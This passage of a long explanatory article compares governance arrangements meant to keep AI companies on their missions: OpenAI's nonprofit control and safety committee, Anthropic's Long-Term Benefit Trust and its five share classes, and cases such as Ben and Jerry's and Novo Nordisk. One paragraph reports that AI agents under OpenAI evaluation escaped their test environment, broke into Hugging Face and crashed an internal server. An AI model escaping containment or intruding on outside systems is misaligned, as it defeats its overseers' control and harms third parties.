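On these numbers, the charity gains from the deal if OpenAI's owners receive less than about $368 billion in total, and loses if they receive more. The loss would be near $500 billion only if the company were worth about $1 trillion, the value at which OpenAI was reportedly hoping to go public. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, subtraction gives a loss of less than $100 billion. Mowshowitz first thought this valuation left out the charity's share, but later corrected the mistake.

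However, simple subtraction understates the charity's loss, because a valuation averages good and bad outcomes, and the charity's old claim paid out only in the good ones. Suppose OpenAI had an equal chance of paying its owners $1 trillion or nothing, making it worth $500 billion on average. The charity's old claim would be worth half of $728 billion, or $364 billion, and its new shares would be worth half of $260 billion, or $130 billion. The charity would lose $234 billion, close to the lower of his two figures.

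But the result depends heavily on the $272 billion estimate. Mowshowitz himself thought it was too low when Levine made it, and OpenAI has raised more money since. Increases in the caps would matter even more. The press reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year, and at that rate $272 billion would have grown to about $812 billion in six years. The charity would then have received $188 billion of a $1 trillion payout, less than it gets from its 26%.

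The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would have been worth as much with the caps in place. OpenAI says it had to restructure to raise money. Mowshowitz replies that it could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps on the old investments. That answers the fundraising argument well, but OpenAI also needed existing investors to cooperate. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, as well as possible objections to the conversion, and would have wanted something in return.

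If OpenAI succeeds on the scale it predicts, the charity will probably have given up a great deal of money. Nobody can reliably estimate the amount without the terms of the old caps and the warrant. Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, but the office's announcement gives no valuation of what the charity gave up.

Control may matter more than the money for the mission. Mowshowitz, who calls the deal a theft, is "reasonably happy" with the provisions on control and thinks they would be worth more than the lost profits if OpenAI respected them. He doubts they will last, because everyone with a financial interest in weakening them will keep trying.

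### The first year under the conditions

The safety committee has used its powers. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more data had caused delays many other times. He said that the committee had met no resistance. His testimony is evidence against the claim by Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". But in the testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter doesn't specify which models the committee delayed or for how long, and some of the delays may predate the restructuring. And since nobody resisted, we still don't know what would happen if the company's managers refused a request.

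A harder test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to put the mission first. The evidence for a breach is thin, because the duty concerns what directors consider, and poor security doesn't show that they were thinking about shareholders.

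Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs, which is more worrying. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd description, because the nonprofit's committee is supposed to check the company's safety decisions.

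Musk's lawsuit could have undone the restructuring. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026), and he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. He argued that they had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had donated money. OpenAI replied that his donations came with no conditions and that he had sued too late.

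The dispute over timing decided the case. OpenAI argued that Musk's donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019, well outside the three-year limit. Musk said he had not known of a completed breach until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously for OpenAI in less than two hours, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims.

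Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its original promises. Musk said he would appeal. Unless he succeeds, the two attorneys general are the only outsiders likely to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose.

Some groups want the attorneys general to review the restructuring again. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta that month to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). Withheld details could matter a great deal, because Bonta agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had given him all the material facts.

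On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO. It said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August its finance chief told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner. By then OpenAI was worth $852 billion, after raising $122 billion in March. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion. Also in March, the Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of its stake's value.

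Further share sales would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake again and make it easier for other shareholders to reach the two-thirds they need to remove a director. The Foundation's right to appoint directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter since the restructuring and of no event that would have required notice to the attorneys general. If OpenAI's bankers want the special shares weakened before the company goes public, the nonprofit's board would have to agree, and Bonta would have 21 days to respond.

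## Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic's founders gave the right to elect most of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than putting a charity in control. The trust is a group of five people who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it issued a special share that gives its seven co-founders a majority in general shareholder votes. The trust can now elect four of the seven directors, and the founders in effect elect the other three. The founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

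### The trust as Anthropic announced it

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021. When it announced the finished design in 2023, Anthropic argued that public benefit status alone would not hold directors to the mission, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Under the trust, the trustees would choose most directors. Anthropic intended the trust to deal with extreme events and to ensure that the company's leaders would check new models for catastrophic risks, even if that meant not being first to market. It did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions.

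The trustees' duty is weaker than the trust's name suggests. They must ensure that Anthropic balances its shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The directors already have to strike this balance. Unlike OpenAI's rule for safety decisions, this requirement doesn't put the mission first.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Two were Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The other three ran charities: Neil Buddy Shah led the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US. Trustees serve one-year terms, and those in office elect new ones. They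 must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust.

Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains from the original group. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, is a former foreign-policy adviser to Senator John McCain and heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. The fifth seat was empty when Stubbs was appointed.

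Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the trustees' pay. Trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, whereas ordinary directors often receive shares. But a trustee can acquire such an interest by taking a job there. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of this job affected anything he did as a trustee, but a trustee who might like such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management.

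The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data. It must also notify the trust before certain major actions, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This right to notice doesn't include a veto.

### How the trust's seats grew

Anthropic phased in the trust's power so it could correct mistakes in an untested design. Under the original plan, the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

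But the trust's directors haven't always had a majority in practice. A forum writer, loops (2026), worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who held each seat in early October 2026. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

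That left three directors appointed by the trust and three who were not. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he had no conflict of interest in the vote. So for more than four months, he and the other two directors not appointed by the trust could have outvoted the trust's three. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

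### The original override

If the trustees consented, Anthropic could change the trust fairly easily. It then needed only the agreement of the shareholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the directors. In case the trustees refused, Anthropic also included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust or its powers on their own.

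The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic reasoned that by then it would have more experience and less need to fix mistakes, while the stakes would be higher. According to an entry in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference, one of two routes before November 2025 required 75% of the voting power, not counting the trust's own shares or non-voting preferred shares. The other involved majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. An automated check only partly confirmed the entry, so the figure is less reliable than the agreement itself would be.

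On that figure, shareholders with just over a quarter of the votes could have saved the trust by supporting it. Outsiders couldn't tell how well this protected the trust, because they didn't know exactly who held which shares.

### Who holds the five classes

The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 divides the company's common stock into five classes. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

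| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
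| F | The Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Amazon and Google therefore have a large financial interest in Anthropic but almost no say in how it is run. If they sell their Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A shares and gain votes. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million nonvoting Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable giving and other public purposes.

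The Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Seven founders decide by majority how to cast its votes, so any four of them control it, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. They are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, who has been at Anthropic since it began and whom the company still calls a co-founder, has no part in the decision, according to Dina (2026) in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

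### Three votes and who wins them

Suppose first that the trustees want to replace one of their own directors, who they think keeps approving hasty releases. Only the trust's single Class T share counts in this decision. The trustees can remove the director and appoint someone else even if every other shareholder objects, including the founders with their 50.1% and the investors with their billions of shares.

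If the trust's four directors agree, they can outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees cannot remove Dario or Daniela Amodei from the board, because those seats depend on the general vote. A dismissed chief executive could therefore remain a director, and his fellow founders would still control every ordinary shareholder decision.

Suppose an investor proposes requiring Anthropic to publish an outside safety review before every release. All the public shareholders support the motion and the founders oppose it. The motion fails because the Class F share alone has more votes than all the Class A shares combined.

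The actual margin would be wider because each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, the founders own about 1.7 billion of these shares, or a tenth of the company's roughly 17 billion shares. This adds at least five percentage points to their vote, so they would win by at least about 55% to 45%.

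Public shareholders decide the result only if no majority of the founders can agree. The Class F votes then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a motion with 70% support among Class A shares would pass with 70% overall.

The same rules apply to the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so public investors cannot elect anyone against the founders' wishes. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to take more risks for profit, but it also prevents shareholders from forcing the founders to be more cautious.

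The last case is an attempt to change or end the trust against the trustees' wishes. A supermajority of investors could do this before the flotation, and Fortune (2026) called the provision a "kill switch" in its report on Fried and Reiter's paper. loops found no such override in the company's charter as it stood in early October. The charter required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock, and loops concluded that any override had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public.

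According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust after the flotation. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' Class E shares as giving them a vote on specified protections. A month before the filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, had described these votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. If the founders want to weaken the trust and the trustees resist, the employees' votes can therefore decide the matter.

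Reuters' reports on the filing do not give the exact majorities required. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from a variety of parties, so the legal test is evidently demanding. Suppose, for illustration, that an override needed the employees' approval and 75% of the general vote, the old figure. The founders would start with 50.1% from their special share and about 5% from their Class A shares, so they would need roughly another 20 points, or just under half of the other shareholders' votes.

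Everyone except the founders would together have less than half of the general vote. If an override requires at least a simple majority of that vote, investors can no longer remove the trust unless a majority of the founders agree or the founders are deadlocked. Morley and colleagues presented the original override as a protection for shareholders, but the new version mainly protects the founders, provided they can win over the staff.

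### When the founders' vote ends

The Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so at least five would have to lose their membership. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026).

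However, the founders can name successors, who count towards the three. They can rank these successors and keep their names confidential. The arrangement could therefore last long after most of the founders have left, and shareholders may not know who will inherit the controlling vote. If the argument for founder control rests on the character and record of these seven people, it is weaker for successors whom outsiders have had no chance to judge.

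The founders can also keep their voting power while giving away almost all their wealth. Lichtenberg puts the limit at 98% of their shares, which would leave each of them with about 4.8 million. Giving away their wealth weakens the financial motive to put profit before safety, and they have pledged to give away 80%. But it also means the founders could own very little of the company's stock and still outvote all the other shareholders.

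The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, since it will still elect a majority of the board and nobody will hold a special majority of the general vote. At that point the board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, citing another Reuters report. Staggered terms make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace a whole board quickly. Anthropic has also prepared for the trust losing its share, in which case the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit.

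### Whether the trust could stop a dangerous release

The trust can advise Anthropic's executives and choose directors, but it has no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The powers Anthropic has described are less direct, and the trust would have to work through the board to block a decision.

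If the trustees learned that Anthropic would release a model with a dangerous fault in two weeks, they could demand information and urge the chief executive to wait. If he refused, they could take their concerns to the four directors they appointed, but directors have to use their own judgement and might disagree. The trustees could then replace them and hope that the new directors ordered a delay. The law allows all of this, but it might take longer than two weeks.

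It is unclear who makes the final decision to release a model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. By contrast, OpenAI's memorandum with California expressly allows a committee of the nonprofit to halt a model's release.

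The trust may not need to intervene openly, because a chief executive who knows that the trustees can replace most of the board has a strong reason to take their warnings seriously. The trustees can also deal with a reckless leadership by removing directors, whereas a committee that reviews one model at a time can only act on individual releases. This makes the trust better suited to dealing with a slow drift away from the mission than with an emergency.

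The trustees also depend on other people to tell them when a model is dangerous. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its members' careers support this view. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety among the trust's intended areas of expertise, but the four trustees in October were known for their work in global health, national security, economics and physics. Christiano, the alignment researcher among the first trustees, has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

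The trustees' main job is to choose and dismiss directors, which does not require the skill to test a model. Bernanke has made decisions under intense pressure, and Stubbs's work on the expansion of the universe contradicted what most of his field believed. Both kinds of experience could help a trustee stand up to a confident chief executive. But the two directors on the safety committee aren't AI specialists either. If the trustees, the directors and management all rely on the same staff for technical evidence, the extra layers of oversight add little protection against a mistake by those staff. The trustees could reduce this risk by using their right to request resources to get independent advice.

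The trustees' independence from management is also open to question. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and its chief executive must still be consulted about new ones. Frazier called the selection of five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Anthropic also uses an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that deals with board nominations. The exemption applies because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

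### What the employees' votes change

Anthropic's founders and employees have a legal way to defeat the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to resign.

An orderly vote could be an improvement because it might give the trustees time to explain themselves and let employees support or oppose them without promising to resign. The founders cannot assume that the staff will agree with them, and employees who joined Anthropic because of its mission might protect the trust from founders who had lost interest in it.

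But the employees' financial interests could push them the other way. Class E shares carry no financial rights, but many of their holders also own ordinary shares or expect to receive them. If the trust insisted on a delay that cut the share price, many of the people voting on its future would stand to lose money.

Anthropic can fairly reply that some override is necessary, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise correct a group that had become incompetent or fanatical. When it announced the trust, the company called it an experiment and wrote that "it is rare to get something like this right on the first try". But the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, now have a central part in deciding whether that check survives.

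For three years outsiders could not examine these rules properly. Morley and colleagues had published a summary, but four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. loops also noted a separate, unpublished voting agreement that might constrain how the trust chooses directors. A company may reasonably keep some contracts private, but the trust agreement is different because Anthropic offers the trust as a reason for the public to have confidence in the company.

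### Whether the trust has ever opposed management

There is no publicly reported case of the trust opposing Anthropic's management. It has appointed directors, but it is not known to have dismissed one over a disagreement or forced the company to delay a model. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary of about two pages by the trust. The report is Anthropic's own assessment of its progress, so the trust is unlikely to start an open dispute with the executives there.

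This lack of visible conflict is hard to interpret because several explanations would look much the same from outside. The trustees may have persuaded management in private, or management may have done nothing they strongly objected to. The trustees may also have failed to notice problems, or been reluctant to challenge the people who consult on their appointments.

OpenAI's safety committee has a somewhat clearer record, because its chair testified under oath that it had formally requested delays twice. Those requests might also have stayed private without the lawsuit in which he testified. Anthropic's trustees have not had to give comparable testimony. They could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing how often they have asked for changes and whether the company made them, even if they left out details of unreleased models.

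## Four comparison cases: Google DeepMind, xAI, Ben and Jerry's, and Novo Nordisk

Anthropic's trust is three years old and OpenAI's present arrangement is one, so both are too new to judge how well they will last. Other companies have been trying for longer to protect a purpose from their owners. Google DeepMind and xAI lost their protections within a few years. The independent board at the ice cream maker Ben and Jerry's lasted about 25 years before the company's owner dismantled it. The same foundation has controlled the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk since 1989.

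### DeepMind asks its owner for independence

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014, the founders required Google to create an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google never named the board's members. Journalists later reported that the board met once, in 2015, and then lapsed.

The founders next tried to change DeepMind's legal form. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, and that one of their ideas was a legal structure that nonprofits use. The talks with Google went on for years, and in April 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff they were over. Instead, a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

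DeepMind had little bargaining power by then because Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned and funded it. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could have resigned, but a new laboratory would have needed an equally rich backer. Their best chance to obtain legal rights was before the sale, when they could still refuse it, but they obtained only a promise whose terms Google has never published.

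In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post explaining the new principles. He may well have more influence over AI now than he would have had at an independent laboratory, but he has it as an executive whom Google can replace.

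### xAI drops its public benefit status

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. According to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025, xAI had given up that status by 9 May 2024, ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. xAI did not announce the change, and at least one of Musk's lawyers continued to describe the company in court as a public benefit corporation.

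xAI gave no public reason, so the case is poor evidence about investor pressure. It is better evidence of how little the status is worth when one person controls the company and nobody outside it has a right to object. OpenAI, by comparison, cannot change its mission without giving California's attorney general 21 days' notice.

xAI merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in February 2026. Fried and Reiter now list "SpaceX/xAI" as a single competitor of OpenAI. SpaceX is a Texas corporation that Musk also controls, and it has announced no public benefit commitment of its own.

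### The independent board at Ben and Jerry's

Ben and Jerry's got many more written commitments than DeepMind did. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and buyers were interested. Unilever, a consumer goods multinational, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to leave some control with an independent board. Unilever would appoint two of the eleven directors. The other nine would choose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them.

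The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block any use of the trademark, including a licence to another manufacturer, if a majority of its members reasonably judged that use inconsistent with the brand's integrity. It also decided where the company's charitable donations went. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and chose the chief executive, to whom all employees ultimately answered.

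For twenty years Unilever and the Ben and Jerry's board kept their quarrels private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, whose closure would have devastated the local economy. Ben and Jerry's kept campaigning for progressive causes, sometimes by naming ice cream flavours after them.

The board and Unilever split openly over Israel, where a businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. His territory included the West Bank. The board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, wanted to end sales there, but Israeli law did not let Zinger sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the West Bank. In July 2021 Ben and Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence promising to stay in Israel "through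 a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and did not control the company's website, so it sent its objection to NBC.

A year later Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued to stop the transfer. Fortune (2022) reported that the complaint relied on the founders' insistence on "explicit language" in the merger agreement to protect the brand. The two sides settled that December. Among other things, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever then rejected her choices, and an arbitrator found the first refusal reasonable.

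The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and political statements and had threatened to dismantle the board. In the latest version of the complaint, from May 2026, the board alleges a "coordinated effort" to take away its powers, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Unilever says it acted within its contractual rights.

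The board lost most of its members during the case. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum changed Ben and Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight board members had gone by late January and that the other two had ties to the parent company.

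Unilever paid Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation about $5 million a year until June 2025, when it stopped after a dispute over an audit. The foundation asked to join the lawsuit that December, and the court agreed, according to McQuiston (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*.

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The judge held that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). Disputes over payments and board governance continue, mainly with Magnum. Co-founder Ben Cohen is campaigning for Magnum to sell the brand (Fortune, 2026).

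The ruling shows a weakness in the veto that the contract of 2000 gave the board. If board members cannot go to court in the company's name, the owner they are supposed to restrain may decide whether anyone enforces the veto. OpenAI's nonprofit is better protected in this respect, because two attorneys general can act if its directors don't.

### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter warn that mission guardians may do too much rather than too little. Their concern is with guardians who choose their own successors and can put the mission ahead of investors' wishes. A company can reward directors for raising profits, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so it cannot give guardians an incentive to pursue the mission well. If investors also can't dismiss the guardians, little stops them from acting on a mistaken or purely personal idea of what the mission requires.

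The result may be what the paper calls "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and set back their own cause. The directors of Ben and Jerry's damaged Unilever, and Zinger ended up with permanent rights instead of a licence that was about to expire. At OpenAI in 2023, the directors put the investors' money at risk, Altman returned, and most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers left. Fried and Reiter expect the danger to grow over time because nobody can foresee who will succeed the guardians. In 2000 the independent seats at Ben and Jerry's went to people who had served quietly on its old board.

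They prefer Anthropic's design, mainly because a supermajority of investors could remove the trust. They also point out that some board decisions needed the support of 61% of the directors or of a particular director elected by investors, and the trust's four of seven seats are only 57%. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that he expects trustees who can be overruled to "back off" when investors object strongly. But the paper came out in May 2026, and since the flotation, investors have needed the founders' support to override the trust.

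The evidence of harm to Unilever is weaker than the paper suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week. A press report that Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Another linked the later departure of Unilever's chief executive to a failed bid for part of the drug maker GSK. The boycott more clearly led American states to sell their pension funds' Unilever shares. Gioino puts these sales at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of what Unilever was worth. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

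The claim that OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted also needs qualifying. Altman would have stayed in charge if they had done nothing. They did lose their seats by trying to remove him, and the attempt may have driven away some researchers, but one of the two the paper names, Mira Murati, had campaigned for his return.

Both boards could equally have failed because they had too little power. Unilever ran Ben and Jerry's staff and website, and OpenAI's employees could leave for Microsoft. An investor override would have weakened both boards further. Fried and Reiter could fairly reply that guardians should know the limits of their power before starting a fight, and they suggest that the Ben and Jerry's directors may not have known theirs.

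### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is publicly traded but controlled by a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company and casts about 77% of the votes, according to the company's annual reports. About 24% of the shares are A shares with ten votes each, and the rest are B shares with one vote each, so the A shares carry about three-quarters of the votes. The foundation's holding company owns all the A shares, which the foundation's rules forbid it to sell, and some B shares.

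The foundation used this power in late 2025. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, its share price had more than halved in a year, and the foundation wanted to replace more directors than the board did. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over as the company's chair. A self-appointing body had overruled the board of a listed company, but it did so to make the company more competitive, which many ordinary investors would have wanted.

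That fits Fried and Reiter's reason for setting Novo Nordisk apart. The foundation's stated purposes are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and to fund medical research and other good causes, and it needs the company's profits to make those grants. OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions, by contrast, may require giving up profit.

The distinction is reasonable, but Ben and Jerry's doesn't clearly belong with the AI companies. The mission written into its contracts covered things like sustainable farming, charity and keeping growth hormones out of milk, which probably helped to sell the ice cream. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the Israel decision fell outside that mission. In 2015 an observer could sensibly have grouped Ben and Jerry's with Novo Nordisk. If so, the paper's only clear example, other than the AI companies, of guardians with a mission opposed to profit is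 actually one of guardians who exceeded their mission.

### What the Danish studies can and cannot show

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for statistical studies. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 of them with about 50,000 other Danish firms from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned firms survived past the age of 40, against 10% of the others. The foundation-owned firms also relied less on debt, which makes it easier to get through a bad year. Shareholders' money financed 52% of their assets on average, against 42% at the other firms.

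Some of this advantage may come from having any committed owner. Foundation-owned firms were not significantly less likely than family-owned firms to close or be taken over. After allowing for differences such as size and profitability, the researchers found that shareholder financing was 11 percentage points higher at foundation-owned firms than at all other firms, but only 6 points higher than at family-owned firms.

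The findings on profit are mixed. *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023), which covers 2000 to 2012, found that foundation-owned companies had slower sales growth and lower accounting returns than other companies, but steadier earnings. Returns did not differ after adjusting for risk. Large foundation-owned companies did better than their peers and small ones did worse. Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2025) compared 296 listed companies worldwide, matched by industry and size, 97 of which were controlled by foundations. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well as the others on profitability and market value. Listed companies tend to be large, so this is compatible with the Danish finding on large companies.

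Foundations helped pay for some of this research. Schröder and Thomsen acknowledge the Novo Nordisk Foundation among their funders. The foundation also supported the survival study, which originally left out this information. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added it.

A bigger problem is that foundation-owned companies already differed from other companies before foundations owned them. A founder typically hands over the shares late in life or in a will, perhaps 30 years after starting the business. A company that went bankrupt in its tenth year never got that far, so it counts as a failure for the other group. The foundation-owned firms in the survival study were also much larger, with an average of 817 employees, compared with 38 at firms in general.

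Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and look separately at firms that had reached the age of 30. By 60, about 80% of the ordinary firms had gone, but only 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This excludes early failures, but a founder is still more likely to endow a steady, profitable company than a struggling one. Schröder and Thomsen call the decision "clearly non-random" and say that cause and effect are hard to separate because this kind of ownership rarely changes. *Foundation ownership and firm growth* instead follows companies through the transfer itself and finds slower sales growth afterwards, although founders may also choose to hand over a company when its fastest growth is behind it.

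Even with these limits, the Danish evidence counts against the broadest version of Fried and Reiter's argument. Self-appointed boards with no personal claim on the profits do not generally ruin companies or their investors. However, the Danish Business Authority supervises Danish foundations, so they are at least partly accountable to an outside body.

The evidence is much less informative about guardians whose mission conflicts with profit. Thomsen and colleagues left out charitable foundations for which the business was a secondary concern, and those are the closest Danish equivalent to OpenAI's nonprofit. They also think foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for most of their growth out of their own earnings. A Danish foundation can turn new investors away and accept slower growth, but an AI company that did so would soon run short of computing power. Its guardians would be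 closer to the Danish position if the company ever earned enough to pay for its own computing power.

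## Anthropic's 2026 flotation: what a slowdown would cost the people who decide on it

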